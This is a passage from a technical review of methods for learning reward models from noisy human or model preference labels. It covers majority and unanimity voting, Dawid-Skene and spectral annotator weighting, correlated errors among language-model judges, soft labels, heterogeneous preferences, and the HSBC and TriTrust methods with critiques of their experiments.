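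Evidence from large reward models favours quality over quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a seed set gave almost no improvement. With curation, 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. This shows a limit of the (1 − 2ε)² rule, which assumes independent errors. If the same mistake recurs across pairs, adding more pairs doesn't average it out. The result isn't a test of repeated labels, though, since curation can improve data in other ways. Neither study holds the number of preference labels fixed while varying the votes per pair, so the choice between more pairs and more votes per pair still rests mostly on arithmetic.

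### Keeping only unanimous pairs

A stricter rule drops every pair on which the annotators disagree. With three labels per pair, the rule keeps a pair with probability (1 − ε)³ + ε³. At ε = 0.2, it keeps 52% of pairs, and 1.5% of those have a false label. The 3,000 labels now yield 520 pairs with about eight errors, equivalent to 488 clean labels by the same measure as before.

The surviving pairs are also easier than the original ones. Suppose annotators err on 5% of clear pairs and 35% of close ones, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. The average flip rate is 20%, but 86% of the clear pairs survive, compared with 32% of the close ones. Close pairs fall from half of the data to 27%, and 13.5% of their remaining labels are false. The overall error rate is 3.7%, more than twice what the simple formula gives. Uneven difficulty also raises the error rate of ordinary majority voting,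 from 10.4% to 14.5%.

The close pairs may be the most useful. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited annotation budget was better spent on pairs with small predicted reward margins. Its labels came from a synthetic oracle, and it assumed every pair costs the same to label, so the advantage might be smaller with human annotators. Applying the unanimity rule to the test set as well will raise measured accuracy even if the reward model hasn't improved.

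Unanimous labels also exaggerate preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three annotators who agree prefer the first item with probability σ(3Δ), so a reward model trained on their labels learns margins three times too large. Replacing Δ with 3Δ in the loss corrects this.

The trade-off between strict and lenient voting is older than preference learning. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on part of the data, then had each predict the labels of the rest. Their majority filter discarded an example if at least two classifiers contradicted its label, and their consensus filter discarded it only if all three did. Requiring unanimity is therefore lenient in their method, but it is strict when annotators must all agree for a pair to be kept.

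The table shows results for satellite land-cover data. Brodley and Friedl gave each label in an easily confused class a 20% chance of being swapped, which made 14% of all labels wrong.

| | No filter | Majority filter | Consensus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels discarded | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| False labels kept | 100% | 18% | 42% |
| Accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier | 76.5% | 85.0% | 82.8% |

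Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when they are scarce. Both filters can discard too many examples of a rarer class, as their dataset on the severity of bush fires shows. The majority filter kept about 2,096 of 2,481 days without a fire but only 49 of 972 days with one. The classifiers couldn't predict the severity of fires, so they rejected nearly all the days with a fire as errors.

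### What voting assumes

Majority voting has no parameter for the flip rate, but it still assumes that the error rate on each pair is below one half and that errors are reasonably independent between annotators.

Adding votes can make labels less accurate even when the average flip rate is below one half. In the earlier example of a misleading feature, a quarter of the pairs had a flip rate of 65% and the rest 5%, for an average of 20%. Taking the majority of three votes lowers this average to 18.5%, but five votes raise it to 19.2%. With an unlimited number of votes it reaches 25%, because the majority is then wrong on every misleading pair.

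Dependence between annotators limits the gains even when every pair has a flip rate of 20%. Suppose that on 30% of pairs all the annotators share one draw, perhaps because the camera angle gives them all the same false impression. Their votes on such a pair are copies of one another. The error rate with five votes is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.8% ≈ 10%

and no number of votes gets it below 6%. Unanimity gives even less protection than usual, since 9.9% of unanimous votes by three annotators are now false instead of 1.5%.

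A worst-case bound can also justify voting. If at most one of the three labels for each pair is false, the majority is right whatever caused the errors. Limiting only the total number of false labels does not guarantee this. Someone who can falsify 20% of 3,000 labels can put the 600 false labels on 300 pairs, two to a pair, and reverse 300 of the 1,000 majorities. Then 30% of the training labels are false, compared with 20% if the developer had collected one label per pair.

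### Weighting annotators by reliability

A plain majority vote gives equal weight to careful and careless annotators. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is wrong on 20.8% of pairs, about twice as often as the best annotator alone.

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979 for combining clinical observations, estimates reliability from the labels themselves. In its general form, each annotator has a table of probabilities for recording each label given each true label. For preference pairs in random order, one number per annotator is usually enough, the probability η of a correct label. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating labels and estimating annotators:

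1. Start with the share of votes for the first item as the probability that it is better.
2. Set each annotator's η to their average agreement with these probabilities.
3. Recompute each pair's probability. A vote for the first item adds log(η/(1 − η)) to its log-odds, and a vote for the second subtracts it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the best annotator disagrees with both others, the best annotator's answer still has a probability of 0.8 under the model. An annotator with η below one half receives a negative weight, as in methods that use signed trust in annotators. RE-PO uses the same formula for the log-odds, but with the reward model's margin in place of the other annotators' votes.

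This precision also requires that each annotator be equally reliable on every pair, that errors be independent given the true label, and that the developer know who gave each label. The labels fit equally well if every true label is reversed and every η is replaced with 1 − η, so the procedure also relies on the initial vote being right more often than not.

In *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022), an iterative method of this family often left fewer false labels than majority voting on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but took much longer to run. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measured the effect on the trained classifier, using 12 simulated annotators and F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. Training on Dawid-Skene labels instead of majority labels raised F1 by 1.2 to 1.8 points with three, five or seven votes per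 item. Human errors are likely to fit such a model less well than simulated ones.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a faster alternative, the spectral meta-learner, to preferences over robot behavior. The method records labels as 1 and −1 and computes the covariance between every two annotators' labels. If errors are independent and each item wins half the time, this covariance is (2η₁ − 1)(2η₂ − 1), so reliable annotators can be identified by their agreement with one another. The method weights annotators by the entries of the covariance matrix's leading eigenvector and labels each pair by the sign of the weighted vote.

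In small groups, the diagonal of the matrix can distort the weights, because every annotator's covariance with themselves is 1, however unreliable they are. For the three annotators above, leaving the diagonal unchanged gives weights in the ratio 1.3 to 1 to 1, so the two weak annotators outvote the strong one. Replacing each diagonal entry with (2η − 1)² gives 4 to 1 to 1.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 users, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. On the Walker task, the spectral labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of crowds. Most improvements were between zero and four percentage points, and they were larger when the users differed more in reliability. In nearly all crowds, the spectral labels also had fewer errors than the best individual user's labels.

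They then trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15. In the crowd where the spectral method had an advantage of about four points, it led to higher returns than majority voting on all three tasks, and its returns on Walker and Quadruped came close to those from perfect labels. In the other crowd, where the two methods made about as many errors as each other, the returns differed little. Each curve averages the six runs left after the team dropped the two best and two worst of ten.

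Every user had to label every pair, so a crowd of 15 requires 15 labels per pair. The experiments don't show whether weighted voting would beat single labels on 15 times as many pairs. But they support replacing a plain majority with weighted voting when a developer already has every user's label for every pair, since the calculation takes only a few lines of code.

### Votes by language models

Language models make repeated labels cheap, but their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the better answer is known. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.44. The number of independent votes to which m such votes are equivalent is approximately

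m / (1 + (m − 1)φ)

For nine votes this gives 2.0 effective votes, and adding more similar judges cannot raise the figure above 1/φ, or 2.3. In the earlier example with shared draws on 30% of pairs, φ is 0.3 and five votes count as about 2.3.

The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of the pairs. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on 99.5%, and the best single judge was right on 95.5%. However, a developer needs a set of pairs with trustworthy labels to find out which judge is best.

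Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. In another test, nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and all nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. Measured against the majority answer of 100 people, 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the models' errors were independent. Some of these items may have had more than one defensible answer, but the models' errors were also highly correlated on easy items. Where at least 80% of people agreed with one another, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

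The obvious remedies didn't help. Choosing the best model from each of the seven developers gave 1.9 effective votes, and asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. The Dawid-Skene model left accuracy on RewardBench unchanged at 92.7% and lowered it on the sentence task from 72.0% to 70.7%. It estimates judges' reliability from how much they agree, so it can give extra weight to judges who share a mistake.

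Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks. This estimate is rougher than the figures for models because it draws labels at random from pooled answers and treats annotators as interchangeable. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so φ may have changed. A developer can measure φ directly, since Kohli's estimates stabilized with about 200 items.

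### Vote shares as soft labels

A majority vote gives 2–1 and 3–0 splits the same label. A developer can instead use the share of votes, 0.67 or 1, as a soft label. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, this gives the same loss as averaging the loss over the three separate labels, so the theoretical results on keeping every label also apply to vote shares.

Taking a majority exaggerates the strength of a preference, while training on the share of votes for each item preserves it. If the true margin is 1, each annotator picks the better item 73% of the time. A majority of three picks it 82% of the time, so a reward model trained on the majority labels learns a margin of 1.53. With five votes, the margin becomes 1.95. Cheng, Asi and Duchi show that in their model this inflation grows roughly with √m, where m is the number of labels per pair. The inflation doesn't change the ranking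 in their model, but it affects any method that uses the size of the margin.

Shares are less suitable when disagreement comes from accidental errors on clear pairs. With uniform flips at ε = 0.2, training on shares gives these pairs a margin of 1.39, the same as with single labels, while a majority of three raises it to 2.15. Shares still give some protection against memorised errors, because a false 2–1 vote can pull a pair's margin no lower than −0.69, whereas the majority label can pull it down without limit.

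### Legitimate minority preferences

Majority voting treats every outvoted label as an error, even when annotators disagree because they want different things. If 60% of annotators prefer a detailed answer and 40% a brief one, a vote among five chooses the detailed answer 68% of the time, and a vote among fifteen chooses it 79% of the time. With enough voters, the majority labels almost always favor the detailed answer and no longer show that some annotators prefer a brief one.

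Majority voting also amplifies biases that annotators share. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, simulated annotators with different ideas of what counts as toxic text. Majority votes on single items tended to inflate bias more than scores built from comparisons between items did. Preference labels are already comparisons, so this result is an argument for spreading them over many pairs instead of collecting repeated votes on a few.

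Keeping the vote share only partly answers the objection. It preserves how divided people were, recording the 60% as 0.6 and giving a margin of 0.41. But a chatbot trained to maximise the score will still give everyone the detailed answer, including the minority who preferred the other one.

Another reply is that some decisions need a single answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, accept this for cases where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They argue that the single answer should have the highest average reward across types of user, which a majority vote can miss because it ignores how much people care. Their example has three equally common types who judge summaries of different lengths:

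| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Annotators of types A and C slightly prefer the medium summary to the short one, while type B strongly prefers the short one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a random annotator chooses the medium summary 50.3% of the time, and a majority vote with one annotator of each type chooses it 55% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens the preference for the medium summary, even though it has the lowest average reward.

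The unanimity rule gives the opposite result. When all three types agree, they choose short 73% of the time, in line with the average reward, because the three types' odds multiply in a unanimous vote and so their margins add up. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a version of DPO that learns the correct average from unanimous votes alone. It needs one label from each type, which three randomly chosen annotators may not provide, and only 9% of the votes in this example are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues also prove that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind must ignore non-unanimous votes to learn the average correctly.

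In a test on HH-RLHF prompts, researchers simulated three types of user, who prefer long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in line with the average reward, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous votes. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. But the researchers redrew each simulated vote until all three types agreed, so they lost no pairs to the unanimity rule. With real annotators, the rule would discard any pair they disagreed on.

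To use all the data, a developer can train one reward model for each type and average their scores. This requires knowing the types, and Chhan and colleagues tested whether spectral weights can reveal them. They simulated 11 users who wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four who wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, the two groups' weights had opposite signs. Later, when the robot did both things well, the groups no longer disagreed about its behaviour, so the weights couldn't separate the groups. The method also requires knowing which annotator gave each label, which the public preference datasets that Chhan and colleagues reviewed typically omit.

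## Conservative voting over candidate reward functions

Majority voting needs several labels for the same pair, but conservative voting can work with one, because each label counts as a vote on candidate reward functions. A candidate gets the vote if it ranks the pair the way the annotator did, and the developer discards candidates with too few votes. Xie and colleagues presented the method, hypothesis space batch cutting (HSBC), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They prove that it never discards the annotator's true reward function as long as no batch of labels contains more false labels than the developer allowed for, whatever causes them.

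### How the method works

The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions still considered possible. At the start it contains every setting of the reward network's weights. HSBC then repeats three steps:

1. Sample M reward functions from the current space. The experiments use M = 16.
2. Let the robot act, cut its movements into segments, and find N pairs of segments that the sampled functions rank differently. Ask the annotator for one label per pair. N is usually 10.
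3. Count how many of the N labels each candidate agrees with, and keep the candidates with at least ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ votes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

A candidate agrees with a label of 1 if it scores the first item at least as high as the second, and with a label of 0 if it scores the second at least as high as the first. The developer chooses the conservativeness level γ, the largest share of false labels allowed for in a batch. With N = 10 labels, a candidate needs all ten votes at γ = 0 and eight at γ = 0.2. The required number of votes is rounded down as a precaution, so small batches can allow for more errors than γ suggests. With N = 5, even γ = 0.05 lowers the requirement to four votes.

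A candidate has to pass every batch. Once it fails one, no later label can bring it back.

In the second step, Xie and colleagues choose pairs using a disagreement score of 4n₁n₂/M², where n₁ of the M sampled functions prefer the first item and n₂ prefer the second. The score is 0 when all the functions agree and 1 when they split evenly. A pair must usually score above 0.75. With 16 functions, this means at least five must prefer each item, so any answer from the annotator will contradict at least five of them. On a simulated walking task with error-free labels, choosing pairs this way sped up learning.

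### One false label among three

Xie and colleagues illustrate the vote with a batch of three labels, the third of which is false. To work through a similar case with numbers, suppose the reward for the walking robot in the mixup example is distance minus w times wobble, the developer knows only that w is between 0 and 4, and the annotator's true w is 1.

| | Extra distance of first item | Extra wobble of first item | Margin | Label | Values of w that agree |
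|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − w | 1, correct | up to 2 |
| Pair 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2w | 0, correct | 0.5 and above |
| Pair 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 − 2w | 0, false | 1.5 and above |

Values of w below 0.5 get one vote, those between 0.5 and 1.5 get two, those between 1.5 and 2 get three, and those above 2 get two. At γ = 0, a candidate needs all three votes, so only values from 1.5 to 2 remain and the true value of 1 is eliminated. At γ = 1/3, two votes are enough, so all values from 0.5 upward remain, including the true value.

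The candidates with the most votes are wrong here, but HSBC doesn't pick the top-voted candidate or identify which label is false.

But the batch removed only an eighth of the original range. If the third label had been correct, the same rule would have removed half, and γ = 0 would have removed three quarters. Allowing for an error makes every batch less informative, even those without errors.

### Why the true reward survives

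If at most two labels in a batch of ten are false, at least eight are correct. A label is correct when it matches the true reward function's ranking, so the true function gets at least eight votes, which is the threshold at γ = 0.2. If no batch has more than two false labels, the true function passes every batch.

This argument doesn't involve probability, so the cause of the two false labels doesn't matter. But at γ = 0, a single false label permanently removes the true function. If each label independently had only a 1% chance of being false, the true function would have about a six-in-a-million chance of remaining after 1,200 labels.

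The guarantee covers only the true function, so HSBC may also keep wrong ones. At γ = 1 the threshold is zero, so HSBC keeps every candidate and the guarantee holds trivially. At lower settings, false labels can help wrong candidates pass. Suppose a rival ranks four of the ten pairs differently from the true function, and the two false labels both fall among those four. The rival agrees with both false labels and with the six correct labels on the other pairs, which gives it eight votes, enough to pass. At γ = 0.5, with five false labels in a batch of ten, the true reward and its exact reverse each get five votes, so both pass.

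### Training networks to pass the vote

A developer can't check every setting of a network's weights. In the experiments, each reward model has three hidden layers of 256 units. Gradient training can't search for networks that pass either, at least not directly, because the number of votes changes in jumps. Xie and colleagues therefore replace both the votes and the threshold with smooth curves. For one batch, the smoothed score is

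σ(β[Σ σ(αmⱼ) − ν(1 − γ)N])

where mⱼ is the candidate's margin in favour of the item that label j marks as preferred. The inner curve turns each vote into a number between 0 and 1, and the outer curve does the same for passing the batch. The settings α and β control how steep the curves are, and ν rescales the threshold. The experiments use α between 5 and 10 and β = 3.

Training maximises the product of these scores over all the batches so far. It starts from 16 different networks in order to find 16 different solutions, and each later round starts from the previous round's networks. A network can do well on the smoothed objective and still fail the exact vote, so a filter then applies the exact rule, removes the networks that fail, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that passed. The robot plans its movements using the average score of the 16 networks.

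The smooth vote also limits the effect of a false label. The slope of a single vote is ασ(αm)(1 − σ(αm)). At α = 5, this is 1.25 when the margin m is 0 and 0.033 when it is −1. A label that clearly conflicts with the network's prediction therefore has almost no effect, much as in the likelihood loss with a known flip rate.

The outer curve adds another limit. At β = 3, the gradient of the log objective is about 20 times as large for a batch in which the network is one vote short as for a batch in which it is one vote over. Once the network has votes to spare, the batch therefore gives it little incentive to fit the remaining labels, which are the false ones if the network ranks the pairs correctly.

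Under the exact count, a network that gives every segment the same score technically agrees with every label, so no cutoff can remove it. Smoothing also fixes this, by giving such a network only half a vote per label.

The proof applies to the full set of functions that pass the vote. The 16 networks are a small sample from that set, so the true reward can remain in the set after every cut even if none of the 16 resembles it.

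### Three assumptions

HSBC first assumes that the hypothesis space contains the true reward. This is easy to satisfy in simulation, where a program computes the true reward from the same measurements that the network receives. But a person may judge the whole sequence, for example by disliking it when a robot repeats itself, and a network that rates each time step separately and adds up the ratings may be unable to express that. Labels that contradict the closest available function then count against the allowance for errors, even if the annotator made no mistakes. The same happens when annotators want different things.

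The second assumption is that true labels are deterministic, meaning the item with the higher true score is always the correct choice. HSBC therefore counts every label that contradicts the true scores as false, even though some such labels are normal under the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a batch of ten pairs, each with a true margin of 1, would contain more than two such labels 53% of the time.

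The rule for choosing pairs may make this worse. As the surviving functions improve, they will tend to disagree mainly on pairs whose true rewards are almost equal, and people make the most errors on such pairs. A γ that was high enough for the first batches could then be too low for later ones.

The last assumption is that no batch contains more false labels than γ allows. Xie and colleagues call γ a worst-case estimate and note that the real error rate is unknown, but the proof holds only if γ is high enough for every batch. They describe the method as "Error Agnostic" in their conference slides, which is fair only if the developer already has a limit that holds.

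### How many labels it needs

A separate theorem bounds the number of labels, but it covers only error-free labels. Let r be the target error rate on new pairs and 1 − δ the probability of reaching it. The number of labels K is then at most on the order of

ζ(d log ζ + log(log(1/r)/δ)) log(1/r)

The VC dimension d measures how flexible the reward functions are. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how quickly the functions disagree on more pairs as they get farther from the true reward function.

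The proof works by showing that each sufficiently large batch at least halves the share of pairs on which the surviving functions disagree. Cutting the target error rate from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 3.3 more batches, since 2^3.3 ≈ 10. With randomly chosen pairs, the corresponding bound grows at least tenfold.

The halving step assumes that every surviving function fits every label in the batch. At γ = 0.2, a surviving function may contradict two labels in ten, so the proof no longer applies. HSBC is therefore guaranteed to keep the true reward when some labels are false and to learn quickly when all labels are correct, but not to learn quickly when some are false. Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more labels, because each batch removes less of the space.

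Even for clean labels, the theorem has little bearing on the networks in the experiments. The batch size it requires grows with d, which for neural networks generally grows at least as fast as the number of weights. These networks have more than 130,000 weights, but their batches contain only ten labels.

### Independent errors

If each label is independently false with probability 0.2, a developer who knows this rate might set γ = 0.2. The true reward then fails the cut in the 32% of batches that contain more than two false labels. Its chance of passing 120 batches in a row is 0.678¹²⁰, or about 5 in 10²¹.

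A higher γ makes the true reward less likely to be rejected but also lets more wrong functions pass. The last column shows how often a function passes one batch if it agrees with each label with probability one half.

| γ | Votes needed out of 10 | Batches over the limit | True reward survives 120 batches | Random function passes one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 89% | practically never | 0.1% |
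| 0.1 | 9 | 62% | practically never | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 32% | practically never | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 12% | 2 in 10 million | 17% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.6% | 46% | 62% |

The random function is a reasonable stand-in for a typical candidate because HSBC queries pairs on which its sampled functions are nearly evenly split. Reducing such a function's chance of survival below one in a million takes five batches (50 labels) at γ = 0.2 and thirty batches (300 labels) at γ = 0.5. Even at γ = 0.5, the true reward is more likely than not to be eliminated within 120 batches. To keep it with 95% probability, the developer would have to allow for seven false labels in each batch of ten, and a random function would then pass about 95% of batches.

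The proof no longer applies once a batch exceeds the limit on false labels, but learning doesn't necessarily fail. At γ = 0.2, a batch of ten labels with three false ones gives the true reward seven votes when it needs eight. A flexible network can reach eight by memorising one of the false labels while ranking everything else correctly. In 120 batches with 20% independent errors, about 240 labels are false. A network that otherwise matches the true reward would have to memorise all 240 at γ = 0, about 58 at γ = 0.2, 19 at γ = 0.3 and one at γ = 0.5. Setting γ = 0.2 therefore cuts the number of false labels the network has to memorise by about three quarters, even though it almost certainly excludes the exact true reward.

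### Choosing γ and building batches

Larger batches ease the trade-off because the share of false labels in a large batch stays closer to its average. If the same 1,200 labels with 20% independent errors are divided into 12 batches of 100, with γ = 0.3, only 0.6% of batches exceed the limit, and the true reward passes all twelve about 93% of the time. A random function passes a batch about 4 times in 100,000. Both results are better than with batches of ten at γ = 0.5, where the true reward passes every batch 46% of the time and a random function passes ten batches (100 labels) 0.9% of the time.

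Large batches also limit how often HSBC can adapt its questions. It chooses all the pairs in a batch using the same sampled functions, so with batches of 100 it can adapt only twelve times. When a robot is still learning to move, the early batches might consist mostly of uninformative clips.

When some annotators consistently reverse their labels, how labels are grouped into batches matters more than the batch size. If one annotator in ten reverses labels and each annotator labels whole batches, one batch in ten is entirely false and the true reward gets no votes in it. If every batch of ten instead contains one label from each annotator, and the other nine are accurate, each batch contains exactly one false label. Then γ = 0.1 is enough for any number of batches.

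Better batching doesn't help when errors depend on a feature of the pairs. In the earlier example, with a flip rate of 65% on the misleading quarter of pairs and 5% on the rest, the true reward agrees with 80% of the labels. A rival that ranks the misleading pairs backwards and all the others correctly agrees with 87.5%. With batches of ten at γ = 0.5, the rival survives 120 batches 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the true reward. If the limit holds in every batch, the true reward survives, but the rival may well survive too, and the votes can't show which of them the annotators had in mind.

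### The experiments

Xie and colleagues avoid the problem of independent errors by flipping a fixed share of randomly chosen labels in each batch and setting γ to that share. With 20% errors, each batch of ten has exactly two false labels, and the true reward gets the eight votes it needs. The simulation therefore tests HSBC under conditions in which its guarantee holds.

They trained each method five times on each of six simulated tasks. Three are standard control problems (balancing a pole on a cart, walking, and getting a humanoid to stand up). In two others, a robot hand turns a cube or a toy bunny, and in the last, a four-legged Go2 robot rears up on its hind legs. A planner simulates between 256 and 1,024 possible action sequences and uses the learned reward to choose among them, whereas PEBBLE trains a policy. The returns are therefore not comparable with those reported for PEBBLE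 or RIME on tasks with similar names.

The table gives the average return on the three control problems at each share of false labels. Higher is better.

| Task and method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, HSBC | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Cartpole, baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Walker, HSBC | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Walker, baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
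| Humanoid, HSBC | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |
| Humanoid, baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |

Planning with the true reward gives 148.6 on Cartpole, 472.9 on Walker and 210.1 on Humanoid. At 30% errors, HSBC reaches 75% of that return on Cartpole and 88% on Walker, compared with 29% and 59% for the baseline. These gaps are large relative to the variation between runs. The Humanoid result is less certain, because the gap to the baseline is 37 and HSBC's five runs at 30% errors have a standard deviation of 27. HSBC also scored higher on Humanoid with 10% errors than with none, which suggests how noisy five runs can be.

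On the other three tasks, returns are negative and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | True reward | HSBC, 0% | Baseline, 0% | HSBC, 20% | Baseline, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| Bunny | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Go2 | −31 | −44 | −62 | −76 | −101 |

The paper is inconsistent about the error rate here. Its table says 20%, while the caption of the matching learning curves says 10%.

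HSBC already led on five of the six tasks with no false labels, so part of its lead at higher error rates does not come from tolerating errors. On Go2, HSBC dropped 32 points with false labels and the baseline dropped 39, a small difference given how much the runs vary. The best evidence for robustness comes from Cartpole, where the baseline was slightly better with clean labels but lost most of its return with false ones.

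The settings also show that errors slow learning. Walker used 800 labels (80 batches) without errors and 1,200 (120 batches) with 20% errors. Cartpole used 500 and 800 labels, and the robot hand used 300 and 400. Part of HSBC's stability between the 0% and 20% columns may therefore come from the extra labels.

### The test of γ

On Walker with 20% errors, Xie and colleagues compared γ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Performance dropped sharply at γ = 0, as the theory predicts. At γ = 0.3, which allows for one more false label per batch than there were, performance was nearly the same as at the correct setting. This is useful evidence that a developer can set γ slightly too high. It doesn't extend to γ = 0.5, where wrong functions pass far more easily, and it doesn't show how much a high setting slows learning on a harder task.

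Performance was also similar with batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 labels at the same error rate. But the simulation flips the same share of labels in every batch, so it couldn't test the main advantage of larger batches, which is that they exceed the error limit less often when errors are independent.

### A single baseline

According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, HSBC significantly outperforms "existing methods" when many labels are false. The results tables compare it with only one, a PEBBLE-style reward learner with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and no protection against errors. The paper discusses RIME and the mixup method MCP as earlier methods for handling false labels but does not compare HSBC with either. The project page lists two baselines, "PREF-BI and Disagreement Learning", but neither name appears in the paper's results.

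The baseline averages 3 reward models, while HSBC averages 16. Xie and colleagues list the ensemble size and the training objective as the only differences between the two methods. Averaging more networks can improve predictions even without voting, which may explain some of HSBC's lead on clean labels. Running the baseline with 16 networks, or HSBC with 3, would separate the effect of ensemble size from that of the training objective.

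The baseline's loss may have made it unusually sensitive to errors on Cartpole. The loss multiplies the reward margin by 10 before applying the logistic function, compared with 3 on the other control problems and Go2 and 0.5 on the hand tasks. On Cartpole, a margin of 0.3 therefore implies 95% confidence, so a false label on a fairly close pair produces almost as large a gradient as one on an obvious pair. The printed formula for this loss mistakenly has the same term for both labels and no logarithm, so the labels cancel out and the baseline could not have learned from it. The code must have used a different formula, but the paper leaves unclear which one.

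HSBC also had the advantage of receiving the true error rate through γ. The baseline did not receive it, although a developer who knows the rate can add it to the likelihood loss with a one-line change. A comparison on equal terms would give both methods the same 16 networks and the same estimate of the error rate, and would flip each label independently.

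## Comparing the methods on the same noise

Xie and colleagues did not compare HSBC with the mixup method MCP, and Hosseini and colleagues later left HSBC out of their tests of MCP. Combining the two papers' results can't show which method handles false labels better, because their experiments differed. Xie and colleagues used a planner to move the robot and flipped a fixed number of labels in each batch. Hosseini and colleagues trained a policy on labels from several annotators, one of whom was unreliable. Finding out which method is better would require running both on the same labels.

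Other recent experiments compare some of the methods, but most were run by the people who invented the winning method. The main exception is Li and colleagues' study of feature-dependent errors, which tested RIME, a filter they had no part in developing.

### Learning which annotators to trust

Hosseini and colleagues' own method, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), learns one number t for each annotator, called trust, and multiplies the reward margin by it:

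P(y = 1) = σ(tΔ)

Trust is positive for an annotator who tends to agree with the reward model, near zero for one whose labels look random, and negative for one who reverses them. Training adjusts trust and the reward model together. The derivative of the loss is t[σ(tΔ) − y] with respect to the margin Δ and Δ[σ(tΔ) − y] with respect to trust t.

Suppose the first item in a pair is better, the model gives a margin of Δ = 3, and a reversed annotator records a 0. When the annotator's trust is t = 1, the label lowers the margin with a slope of 0.953, as in ordinary training, and lowers the trust with a slope of 2.86. Once trust has fallen to t = −0.8, the slope on the margin is −0.067, so the same label now raises the margin and the reversed annotator's labels have become useful evidence.

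Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted labels the same, so the labels alone can't determine which version is right. TTP relies on its starting point to select one. Every annotator begins with equal trust and every margin begins at zero, so each label initially pushes the margin towards the recorded choice with a slope of 0.5. On a clear pair, the average push is 0.25 in the right direction with three reliable annotators and one reversed, but 0.25 in the wrong direction with one reliable and three reversed.

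TTP needs more reliable annotators than reversed ones, because random annotators add nothing on average. Hosseini and colleagues checked this in simulations without a robot, using every possible mixture of ten reliable, random and reversed annotators. TTP found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. It did no better than chance when their numbers were equal, and it learned the opposite preference when there were more reversed annotators.

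TTP's success depends as much on the reward model's starting point as on the number of reliable annotators. When the reward model began with large random margins, TTP found the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable annotators and one whose labels were reversed. TTP also needs consistent annotators. An annotator who reversed half of their labels at random ended up with trust near zero, so TTP ignored their labels.

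### Results with one unreliable annotator

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots using preferences from four annotators, who each labelled a separate set of pairs. No pair had more than one label, so a majority vote was impossible. The researchers ran each method ten times.

| Task | One reversed annotator | One random annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep-Into (success) | TTP about 85%, RIME about half of that, MCP and PEBBLE near zero | Every method learns, with TTP ahead of RIME, and MCP and PEBBLE below both |
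| Cheetah-Run (return) | TTP about 800, all others at most 570 | TTP matches training on the true reward, with a smaller lead |
| Door-Open (success) | TTP stays high, PEBBLE falls sharply | TTP stays high |

On Sweep-Into, a robot trained on the true reward succeeded every time. With a random annotator, RIME learned faster than TTP at first, but TTP later overtook it.

These results come from the TTP paper, which acknowledges that MCP and RIME were not designed for a reversed annotator. But neither method uses the annotators' identities, so if pairs go to annotators at random, the reversed one has the same effect on them as uniform flips at 25%. The RIME paper tested its method with uniform flips at 30%. MCP's failure may therefore show that it can't handle 25% uniform flips on this task.

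The two conditions also differ in how many labels are false. Half of a random annotator's labels are right by chance, so replacing the reversed annotator with a random one cuts the added errors from 25% to 12.5%. This reduction in errors accounts for some of the improvement in the right-hand column.

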